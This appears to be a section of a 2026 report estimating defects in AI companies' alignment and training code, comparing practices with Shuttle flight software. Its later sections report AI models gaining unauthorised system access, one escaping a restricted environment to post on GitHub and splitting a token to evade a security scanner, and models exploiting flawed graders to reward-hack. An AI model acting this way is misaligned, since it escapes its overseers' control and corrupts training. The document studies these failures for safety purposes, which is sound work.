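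Nobody outside the company has checked these numbers. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this had not happened, even at Anthropic. It was written well before May 2026, so its conclusion and the company's numbers could both be right.

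*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In 1,278 code repositories from 179 prominent AI developers and another 857 from larger organisations with AI projects, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use by the end of the study period. This is a lower limit, because programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

| Where | What the figure counts | AI share |
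|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged lines attributed to Claude | More than 80% |
| Anthropic, leaders' estimate | All code, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more |
| Customer-support software firm, April 2026 | Pull requests that the firm labels as AI-written | About 90% |
| Repositories with AI projects | Pull requests with traces of AI use | 17% |

The difference between Anthropic's two figures could matter for alignment code, because researchers probably do some alignment work in scripts meant for a single experiment. AI may write an even larger share of those scripts, and they may get less review than product code.

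### Review and quality at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the customer-support firm told its programmers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The researchers also compared the change in programmers' output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by 46%, so other changes at the company must have contributed to the doubling.

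The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The firm coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
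| Review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

He and colleagues looked for a drop in quality and found none. Their main measure, the share of pull requests that were reverts (which undo an earlier change), fell slightly over the period. They consider this evidence against a sudden decline, but warn that reverts miss many defects and do not measure how easy the code is to maintain.

The revert rate is an especially poor measure for alignment code. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a failure and traces it to that change, and neither is likely with a silent defect like BLOOM's.

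Teams can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. At this firm, bug-fix pull requests per programmer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes corrected old defects or new ones from AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is mildly reassuring, but a colleague might have fixed a defect instead, or nobody might have noticed it yet.

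In the study, AI-written pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely than others to undo an earlier change. This does not show that AI-written code was more reliable, because the figure does not measure how often people later undid AI-written changes. Perhaps people prefer to undo changes themselves rather than ask an AI to do it.

Human review has also become less common in code that AI developers share. In *Comprehension Audits*, about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and this rate barely changed. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may have caused it. Among "fleet operators", who apparently run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, from about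 50% for the same group in early 2024. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell to 40%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI received no explicit review before being closed. About two thirds of these came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved such changes faster, and with less scrutiny, than joint changes from core members. The pattern was reversed for code written by people alone.

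### Reasons to expect fewer defects

An AI reviewer can read every change, however many there are, and Anthropic now runs one on all proposed changes to its codebase. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Those bugs had escaped every check the company had at the time. However, Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, and engineers may start to ignore a tool that raises too many.

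AI can assist human reviewers without replacing them. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of developers had no experience with AI review. Most used AI to understand a change before judging it (79%) and checked whether the AI's comments were valid (89%). Only 13% to 23% let AI generate review comments without supervision.

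AI can also make repairs that people keep putting off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. In another case, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, instead of the usual two or three days.

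Perhaps the most ambitious example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a Claude model to translate much of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler helps prevent memory errors. According to his announcement, reposted on bubbles.town, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests and fixed several memory leaks. Anthropic put it into its coding tool, Claude Code, in June 2026, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it contained the new version.

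Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and no one seems to have published a count of the defects found since. Still, many people use Claude Code, and they would probably have complained about serious failures. The project also had an unusually good standard for judging test results, because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one, while programmers who write a new reward function have no comparable standard.

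Independent research also offers some support. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, programmers took over code that others had written with AI. The experiment found no sign that the code was harder to maintain.

### Reasons to expect more defects

Other studies that He and colleagues cite are less favourable. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, sped up at first, but their code became more complex over the long term. Liu and colleagues found that AI-written code introduces technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. Popescu and colleagues found that programmers have to change code written by AI agents more often. These findings are not defect counts, but programmers have more opportunities to make mistakes in code that is complex or changes often.

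People may also understand their own software less well. One Anthropic employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Reviewers need to know what the code is supposed to do. The Shuttle's managers worried about losing experienced people for much the same reason.

An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of an AI programmer. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. If Claude misreads an ambiguous instruction while writing a grader, it may misread it the same way while reviewing the grader or writing its tests. Anthropic tested its reviewer on bugs its engineers had written, so the reviewer might catch fewer than a third of the bugs that Claude writes. The engineers' bugs had also caused visible incidents, and the crashed training jobs and the failing tests in Bun were visible too, so none of these successes shows that AI can find silent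 defects.

Even if AI review works well, the volume of new code can outweigh it. Suppose that human review removes 65% of the defects in the changes it covers, the average that Jones gives for formal inspections, and that AI review removes a third of those that remain. With the coverage at the customer-support firm, the share of defects that gets through both is

before: (1 − 0.89 × 0.65) × (1 − 0.19 × 0.33) ≈ 0.40

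after: (1 − 0.68 × 0.65) × (1 − 0.84 × 0.33) ≈ 0.40

In this example, AI review almost exactly makes up for the loss of human review. If approvals without a comment catch no defects, the share of defects that get through falls from about 70% to 62%. But the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests, so if each contained as many defects as before, about three times as many defects would get through. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, which would raise the total further.

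Both sides could therefore be right, because AI could reduce defects per line while increasing the total in the program. For a training run, the total in the code it uses matters more than the rate per line, because one defect in the wrong place can affect the entire model.

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and it expects that people will eventually only review code rather than write it. A company in that position can slow down, add reviewers or accept less human review. The customer-support firm mostly accepted less human review, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

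### What companies check before and during training

AI companies used to publish little about how they check a training run before it starts. They began publishing more after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls the use of safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for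 AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Several of OpenAI's guidelines would help to prevent or find defects in alignment code. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, they include the following:

- AI agents and people review the training data.
- Automated graders have no access to a model's chain of thought.
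- Developers keep records that nobody can alter of what agents did during training.
- Developers can trace every later use of a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or score answers.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.
- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run.

The second guideline addresses the defect that OpenAI and Anthropic had both found in their reward code. The fourth would make a defect easier to contain, because a model trained with faulty rewards can pass its faults on to other models if it grades their answers. The veto gives more people a chance to stop a run, but a manager who reads a safety case is unlikely to notice a mistake in the code unless someone else has already looked for it.

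By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage of development. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The result of that test is easy to check, because a model either reaches the internet or does not, but it is much harder to check whether a reward function favours honest answers.

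Anthropic described its own changes at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which traces the incidents partly to a misconfigured evaluation environment that gave models internet access. An outside company ran this environment, so checking only Anthropic's own code would not have been enough. Anthropic also blames the models' behaviour, including their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better software could have blocked the internet access but would not have removed that willingness.

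*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Some environments remained closed until people could review them or engineers could update the monitoring. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before it could return. This effort resembles the Shuttle programme's long search for dangerous defects after the Challenger accident, but was much shorter.

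Most of these measures monitor or contain the model instead of checking the software that trains it. Like a final system test, they can still reveal some defects in alignment code, but only if the defect changes the model's behaviour in a way that someone is looking for. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute wants to help the industry develop better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not intend to make them compulsory.

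### Comparison with flight software

The table compares these practices with those for the Shuttle and airliners. "Not publicly known" means that a company may follow the practice without saying so.

| Practice | Flight software | AI training code | At AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable requirements | Shuttle developers and NASA spent 9 months agreeing on them for each release | Companies have not shown how they fix requirements for training code before writing it | Not publicly known |
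| Independent verification | An outside company checked the Shuttle's code; DO-178C requires independent checks | Outsiders review some incidents, and OpenAI's managers review runs | Partly present |
| Small volume of changes | A typical Shuttle release changed 2–3% of the lines | Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as many lines as in 2024, but the figure for training code is private | Not publicly known |
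| Root-cause analysis of each defect | Shuttle developers traced each defect to its cause and searched for similar ones | Companies investigate major incidents | Partly present |
| Tool qualification | Developers must show that certain tools work | Amazon tests its training frameworks, and Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past bugs | Partly present |

The entries for independent verification and root-cause analysis are generous to the AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, planned to review Anthropic's incidents, but investigating a known failure is different from searching for defects in code that seems to work. The Shuttle's developers also analysed defects that had never caused a failure in flight, whereas the AI companies' published investigations mostly concern events too serious to ignore.

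Tests of the tools are also less thorough than DO-178C would require. A compiler usually translates the same code in the same way, so evidence about one version stays useful until the version changes. An AI model can respond differently to the same request, and companies replace their models every few months. Engineers would need fresh evidence about each new model before they could rely on it to write or review alignment code.

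Companies could adopt slower, stricter practices for only part of their code, as aviation does with the levels of DO-178C. They could start with the code that calculates rewards and decides what graders can read, because it is probably much smaller than the rest and defects in it can directly train a model to behave wrongly. But it would be hard to decide which other code to include. The defect that damaged BLOOM was in an optimizer, which few people would have classified as safety software.

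## Estimating the defects in alignment code from these rates

AI companies don't publish the size or defect density of their alignment code, so any estimate has to combine defect rates from other software with guesses. Such an estimate shows how low the defect rate would have to be for the code to be free of dangerous defects, and which missing measurements would change the estimate most, but it cannot show how many defects a particular company's code has.

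### The inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | 200 KLOC | Assumed; about half the size of the Shuttle's main program |
| Residual density, ordinary | 1 per KLOC | Measured in other software; the low end of McConnell's industry range |
| Residual density, excellent | 0.1 per KLOC | Measured in other software; about the rate for later Shuttle changes and Praxis's programs |
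| Critical fraction, high | 1 in 50 | Measured in the Shuttle's ascent and entry software |
| Critical fraction, low | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| Code changed per week | 20 KLOC | Assumed |
| Share of defects cleared per week | 5% | Assumed |

Even the measured values are assumptions when applied to alignment code. A density of 1 defect per KLOC probably underestimates the defects in AI companies' code, because it describes some of the better commercial products, while researchers may write training scripts quickly and for their own use.

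A defect in alignment code is critical if it could lead a company to use a model that behaves dangerously. The two critical fractions can describe the same code with and without other safeguards. If 1 defect in 50 were critical without evaluations and monitoring, and adding them kept 95% of those defects from leading to the use of a dangerous model, the fraction would fall to 1 in 1,000.

### A codebase at one moment

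The estimate needs three short formulas:

residual defects N = size × density

expected critical defects K = N × critical fraction

chance of at least one critical defect = 1 − e^(−K)

If each defect independently has a probability f of being critical, the chance that none of the N defects is critical is (1 − f)^N. For small f this is very close to e^(−Nf), or e^(−K). With 20 defects and a critical fraction of 1 in 50, the exact chance is 66.8% and the approximation gives 67.0%.

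The table shows the results for 200 KLOC. It includes a density of 5, close to the rate that Hopkins and Hatton found in the NAG library after decades of use.

| Defects per KLOC | Residual defects | K at 1 in 50 | Chance of at least one | K at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 98% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.02 | 2% |
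| 0.013 | 2.6 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.003 | 0.3% |

For a 95% chance of having no critical defect, K must be about 0.051, because e^(−0.051) is 0.95. If 1 in 50 defects is critical, the whole codebase could contain 2.6 defects on average, or about 0.013 per KLOC. That is a third of the rate Praxis reported for its banking software, which took a year to specify. If 1 in 1,000 is critical, the code could contain about 51 defects, or 0.26 per KLOC, a rate the best teams have achieved.

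A critical defect does harm only if something triggers it, so the chance of disaster is lower than the 98% chance that such a defect exists. Several of the Shuttle's critical defects needed very unlikely events to trigger them. Defects in training code may be more likely to be triggered, because a long run executes the same lines millions of times. Some will still have no effect, for instance if they are in an option that nobody switches on.

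### Which input matters most

K is a product, so doubling the size, the density or the critical fraction doubles it. The critical fraction affects the result most because it is the least certain. Changing it from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the chance of a critical defect from 98% to 18%, while reducing the density from 1 to 0.1 lowers it only to 33%. The true fraction might also be well outside this range, such as 1 in 10 for code that calculates rewards and practically zero for code that draws charts.

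When K is large, small improvements in defect density do little to reduce the chance of at least one critical defect. A company that halved its density from 1 to 0.5 would lower K from 4 to 2, but that chance would fall only from 98% to 86%. The company would expect half as many critical defects, which is worthwhile, but it still could not reasonably claim to have none.

The formula also assumes that critical defects occur independently. If they always came in groups of four, a K of 4 would mean one group on average, and the chance of at least one defect would be 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, instead of 98%. Clustering makes a program more likely to have no critical defects, but a program that has one will probably have several. Defects in the NAG library were less clustered than in this example.

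Uncertainty about the density has a similar effect. If a company's density is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, and 1 in 50 defects is critical, the chance of a critical defect is about 66%, the average of 33% and nearly 100%. Using the average density of 1 for every company would give 98%, which is too high for the careful ones.

### Code that keeps changing

The estimate so far describes code that nobody is changing. If programmers change 20 KLOC a week and leave 1 defect per KLOC in the new lines, they add 20 defects a week. That would be the output of about 32 programmers at the customer-support firm that He and colleagues studied. If people also clear 5% of the defects present each week, by repairing them or by deleting the code that contains them, the number follows this rule:

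defects next week = 0.95 × defects this week + 20

The number of defects stops rising at 400, because 5% of 400 is 20. Starting from 200 defects, the code would have about 300 after three months and 386 after a year. If its size stayed at 200 KLOC, the density would settle at 2 per KLOC, twice the density of the new lines. With 400 defects, K would be 8 if 1 in 50 were critical. If 1 in 1,000 were critical, K would be 0.4, and the chance of a critical defect would be 33% instead of 18%.

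Halving the defects in new code or doubling the share cleared each week would reduce the final number of defects to 200. An eightfold rise in weekly changes, like the one Anthropic reports for its engineers' output, would raise it to 3,200 if nothing else changed. But faster programmers may also delete old code faster, and AI tools may clear more defects, so the real increase could be much smaller.

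A company could stop changing the code before an important run. With no new defects, the 400 existing ones would fall by half about every 13 weeks. If 1 in 50 defects is critical, a 95% chance of having no critical defect requires reducing the total to 2.6, which would take nearly two years. This estimate is optimistic because the defects that remain longest are usually the hardest to find.

The expected number of defects rises considerably when some of them are silent. Wen and colleagues found that about half the problems in the training frameworks they tested were silent. If 10 of the 20 new defects each week are silent, and people clear 5% of the visible defects but only 0.5% of the silent ones each week, the visible defects level off at 200. About 460 silent defects build up in the first year, and their number continues to rise towards 2,000. Both clearance rates are guesses, but the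 comparison shows that a team can keep its list of known defects short while the code gets steadily worse.

### Reasons the outcome could be worse

The formula counts a defect in a reward function like any other, although training can teach a model to trigger it repeatedly. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately put flaws into the grader for some arithmetic tasks. When trained with a correct grader, the model solved 85.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. When trained with a grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python", it solved 0.6%. With a grader that wrongly rewarded answers beginning with "Certainly", progress stopped at 64.3%.

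Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a more general version of this argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), years before companies trained models this way. His example is the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron for Mickey Mouse in the film *Fantasia*. If the broom's program maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, the broom will keep fetching water, because that probability never quite reaches 1. He concludes that with such an open-ended goal "even small errors in the system's objective function will blow up".

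However, models do not learn to exploit every flaw during training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. In another experiment in the same review, researchers planted eight biases in the models that graded answers. The model being trained learned to exploit six of them, within 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Extreme cases are also easy to notice. With one faulty grader, 94% of a model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:", which anyone who read a few of them would have seen. The flaws to worry about are those that reward plausible answers, such as slightly flattering or overconfident ones.

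Published defect densities mostly count defects that somebody noticed, which is another reason to expect more defects than the old rates suggest. Studies of deep-learning software found that 24% and 52% of defects were silent. If the share in training code falls in that range and the borrowed density includes only visible defects, the true density is 1.3 to 2.1 times the borrowed one. This correction is modest compared with the uncertainty in the critical fraction. Silence has a larger effect by keeping defects in the code longer, as in the churn model. Tools such as TrainCheck could reduce this effect, though not for mistakes in a reward.

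The most serious argument is that a company might not get a second chance. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers must align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time a system is capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, he writes, but after that point "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Software engineers have normally reached low defect rates by observing failures and fixing their causes, as the Shuttle's developers did for three decades.

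Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) illustrates the danger with the loss of NASA's Viking 1 lander to a software defect. The lander had worked on Mars for six years and could receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Retraining a dangerous model has the same weakness, because it corrects a defect only while people can still notice the problem and control the system.

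This argument changes how small K needs to be, but not K itself, and Yudkowsky's case for K does not depend on coding mistakes. If 1 in 50 defects were critical, a company that wanted a 99.9% chance of no critical defects in 200 KLOC would need a density of 0.00025 defects per KLOC, or one defect in four million lines. No project in the published record has come close to that, so safety would have to depend on something other than defect-free code.

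Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that there will be a first critical try, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he expects people to learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky argues that conditions change too much for this earlier experience to be a reliable guide, though he does not claim that it is worthless. He compares it to lending someone ten dollars, which does not show whether they would steal a billion. One commenter under his essay calls this a quantitative disagreement about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

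Whether tests on a weak model will reveal a defect in code probably depends on the kind of defect. An optimizer that applies a gradient eight times too strongly does so whether the model is weak or strong, so engineers can find the mistake in a small, harmless run. A flaw in a reward function may do nothing until a model is capable enough to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* reports evidence of this from one automatic grader, which recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Good results in early runs are therefore much better evidence about optimizers than about graders.

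### Reasons it could be better

Flight software has to be right nearly every time it runs, while a model learns from many examples and can tolerate mistakes in some of them. If a grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, at random, the useful part of the training signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Theory predicts that when J is above zero, the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. It should learn nothing when J is zero and the wrong thing when J is below zero. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% for a model trained with correct rewards.

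This tolerance has limits, since another model collapsed when researchers reversed only 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Most of the experiments also concern mathematics, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would still learn to be honest. Software defects, such as the one in `preferred`, are seldom random, so research on random noise is less reassuring about faulty code than about careless human raters.

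Companies also test how the finished model behaves, which they can do without finding the defect behind any misbehavior. OpenAI argues more broadly for learning from models in use, which it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected a sudden leap to very powerful AI but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, each system can provide lessons for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI adds that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones.

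OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work for long periods, whose limited internal use revealed behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. The model was supposed to post results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment and published them on GitHub. In another task, it split a password-like token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concludes, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

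The example supports both sides. OpenAI noticed the failures and corrected them before giving more people access, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. But its tests had missed them, and one result became public before anyone intervened. The same month, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Iterative deployment works well when early failures are small and visible, but it offers little protection against a failure that is large and hard to see.

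Good test results can also hide a serious defect in training code. When researchers trained a version of Qwen with random rewards, its accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved, but one explanation is that it had already seen many of the test questions. A team whose reward function returned random numbers could have seen that improvement and concluded that its code worked.

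If a company finds a defect, it can usually repair the code and train the model again. This is an advantage over a spacecraft, but retraining is expensive and may not remove every effect of the defect, because companies often train new models on text that older ones wrote (distillation). In one experiment, 1.2% of such text showed a model cheating on its tasks, and two of the six models trained on it began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Removing the examples of cheating prevented this. A company that repairs a reward function should therefore also check the data produced by models trained with the defective version.

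OpenAI argues for several layers of protection, as in aerospace and nuclear power, so that an incident happens only if all of them fail. But AI-based safeguards may often fail together. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If each judge missed 10% of bad answers, nine independent judges would all miss one bad answer in a billion, while two would both miss one in a hundred.

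### Reasons the count itself could be misleading

Some of the most important mistakes in alignment may not be coding errors. Soares thinks the serious question is whether people have specified the right objective, and an experiment in *Checking the Checkers* supports his concern. Researchers trained a model to satisfy a list of written criteria, which a strong AI grader applied fairly accurately. But when judges compared answers without the list, they preferred the original model's answers for 78% of the prompts. More accurate grading could not have fixed this, because the problem was in the criteria. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents also stemmed from a flawed specification.

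This is a good reason not to treat K as a measure of the total danger, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because mistakes in the specification add to coding mistakes. A careful specification may also be of little use if the code doesn't implement it. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to keep their models' reasoning away from graders, but defects exposed it to them.

Lines of code may also be the wrong unit. In a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares points out that when a model tries to escape from a test environment, no programmer can find the line that caused it and change "true" to "false". The behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. But he adds that people do write the code for the process that shapes those weights, and a defect density can describe that code.

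The objection is stronger for configuration and data. *Checking the Checkers* compared four configurations of common programs that grade mathematics. One configuration accepted 95% of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, and another accepted only 54%. A few settings can therefore make a grader reject nearly half of such answers, but they would barely change a count of defects per KLOC.

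For data, the number of mistakes per task or label is a more natural measure, and the same review contains several such rates:

| What researchers checked | Problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems in HumanEval | Wrong reference solution | 11% |
| Labels for steps of mathematical reasoning in PRM800K | Wrong label | About 20% |
| Software repair tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified | Tests can pass a solution known to be wrong | 28.5% |
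| Tests that a language model wrote to repair faulty ones | Test rejects the correct solution | 61.9% |
| Sample of tasks that turn questions into database queries | Wrong annotation | 62% |

These are public collections, and AI companies may check their private ones more carefully. Still, the rates are high enough that data could easily contain more mistakes than code. If a company trained a model on 1,000 tasks and 11% had wrong answer keys, 110 tasks would be faulty, compared with 200 residual defects in the whole assumed codebase. Most faulty tasks would affect only themselves, but one defect in the code that scores every task could affect all 1,000.

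### What a company could measure

An AI company could replace most of the assumptions with measurements of its own. One method is to plant defects on purpose. Engineers put known mistakes into a copy of the code, ask reviewers and testers to look for defects without telling them which are planted, and see how many of the planted ones they find:

estimated real defects = real defects found × (planted defects / planted defects found)

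If the engineers plant 50 defects and the reviewers find 30 of them, the reviewers catch 60%. If they also find 24 real defects, the estimated total of real defects is 24 / 0.6, or 40, so about 16 remain. This method tends to underestimate the total because planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones. If the reviewers catch only 30% of real defects, the total is 80 and 56 remain.

Copies of past defects would make the test more realistic. A company could plant the mistake that damaged BLOOM, a tie-breaking rule that always favours the first answer, or a path that lets a grader read a model's reasoning. The company would also learn which kinds of defect its checks tend to miss. The engineers have to keep the planted defects out of real training runs, most easily by using a separate copy of the code.

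A second method, called capture–recapture, needs no planted defects. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the number of marked fish they catch again. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. Two reviewers examine the same code separately, and someone compares their lists. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the method requires the number of defects that only the first reviewer found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. If the first reviewer found n₁ in total, the second found n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimate is

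total defects = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, two reviewers read 10 KLOC chosen at random from the 200. The first finds 24 defects and the second finds 20, including 12 of the first reviewer's 24. The second reviewer therefore seems to catch about half of all defects, which puts the total at about 40. Together the reviewers found 32 different defects, so about 8 remain. The code had about 4 defects per KLOC before the review, and if the sample is typical, the other 190 KLOC contain about 760 defects. With a critical fraction of 1 in 50, about 15 of those would be critical.

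Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. With 10 shared defects instead of 12, the estimate is 48 and 14 remain; with 14, it is 34 and 4 remain. If the reviewers find no defects in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, although the lack of overlap suggests that many defects remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results. Using that many would be expensive for a whole codebase but not for a sample.

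The simple formula also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose the code contains 100 defects, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half. Each reviewer finds 60 defects, and on average 45 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of 80 defects. The reviewers have found 75 between them, so they would expect 5 more, but 25 remain. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate models in which defects differ in difficulty, testers differ in skill, or both. According to a review it cites, the most effective estimators allow for one of these differences but not both.

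Shared blind spots cause the same error. Two copies of one AI model would probably produce similar lists, and the large overlap would make the code look nearly free of defects. A person and an AI model, or two models from different companies, would be a better pair. Even then, the estimate leaves out any defect that neither reviewer could recognise, such as a grader having access to a model's reasoning when nobody has told the reviewers to look for that.

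Neither method estimates the critical fraction. To estimate it, a company would have to record every defect it finds and grade the worst result each could have had, as the Shuttle's engineers did. If none of the first 500 defects were critical, the 3/n rule would put the fraction below 0.6% with 95% confidence. Putting it below 0.1% would take 3,000 defects without a critical one. Even with a long log, the estimate could be too low if dangerous defects are harder to find than harmless ones, so the company should also compare how often its reviewers catch planted defects of each severity.

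The log should include the date when each defect entered the code, which version-control software can usually supply. The company could use these dates to test the churn model. If people cleared 5% of all defects every week, only about 7% of the cleared defects would be more than a year old. If the log showed 20%, some defects must be surviving much longer than the rest, and the company should expect to have more old ones it has not found. The company would also need to know which training runs used the faulty code, because fixing the code does not fix the models already trained with it.
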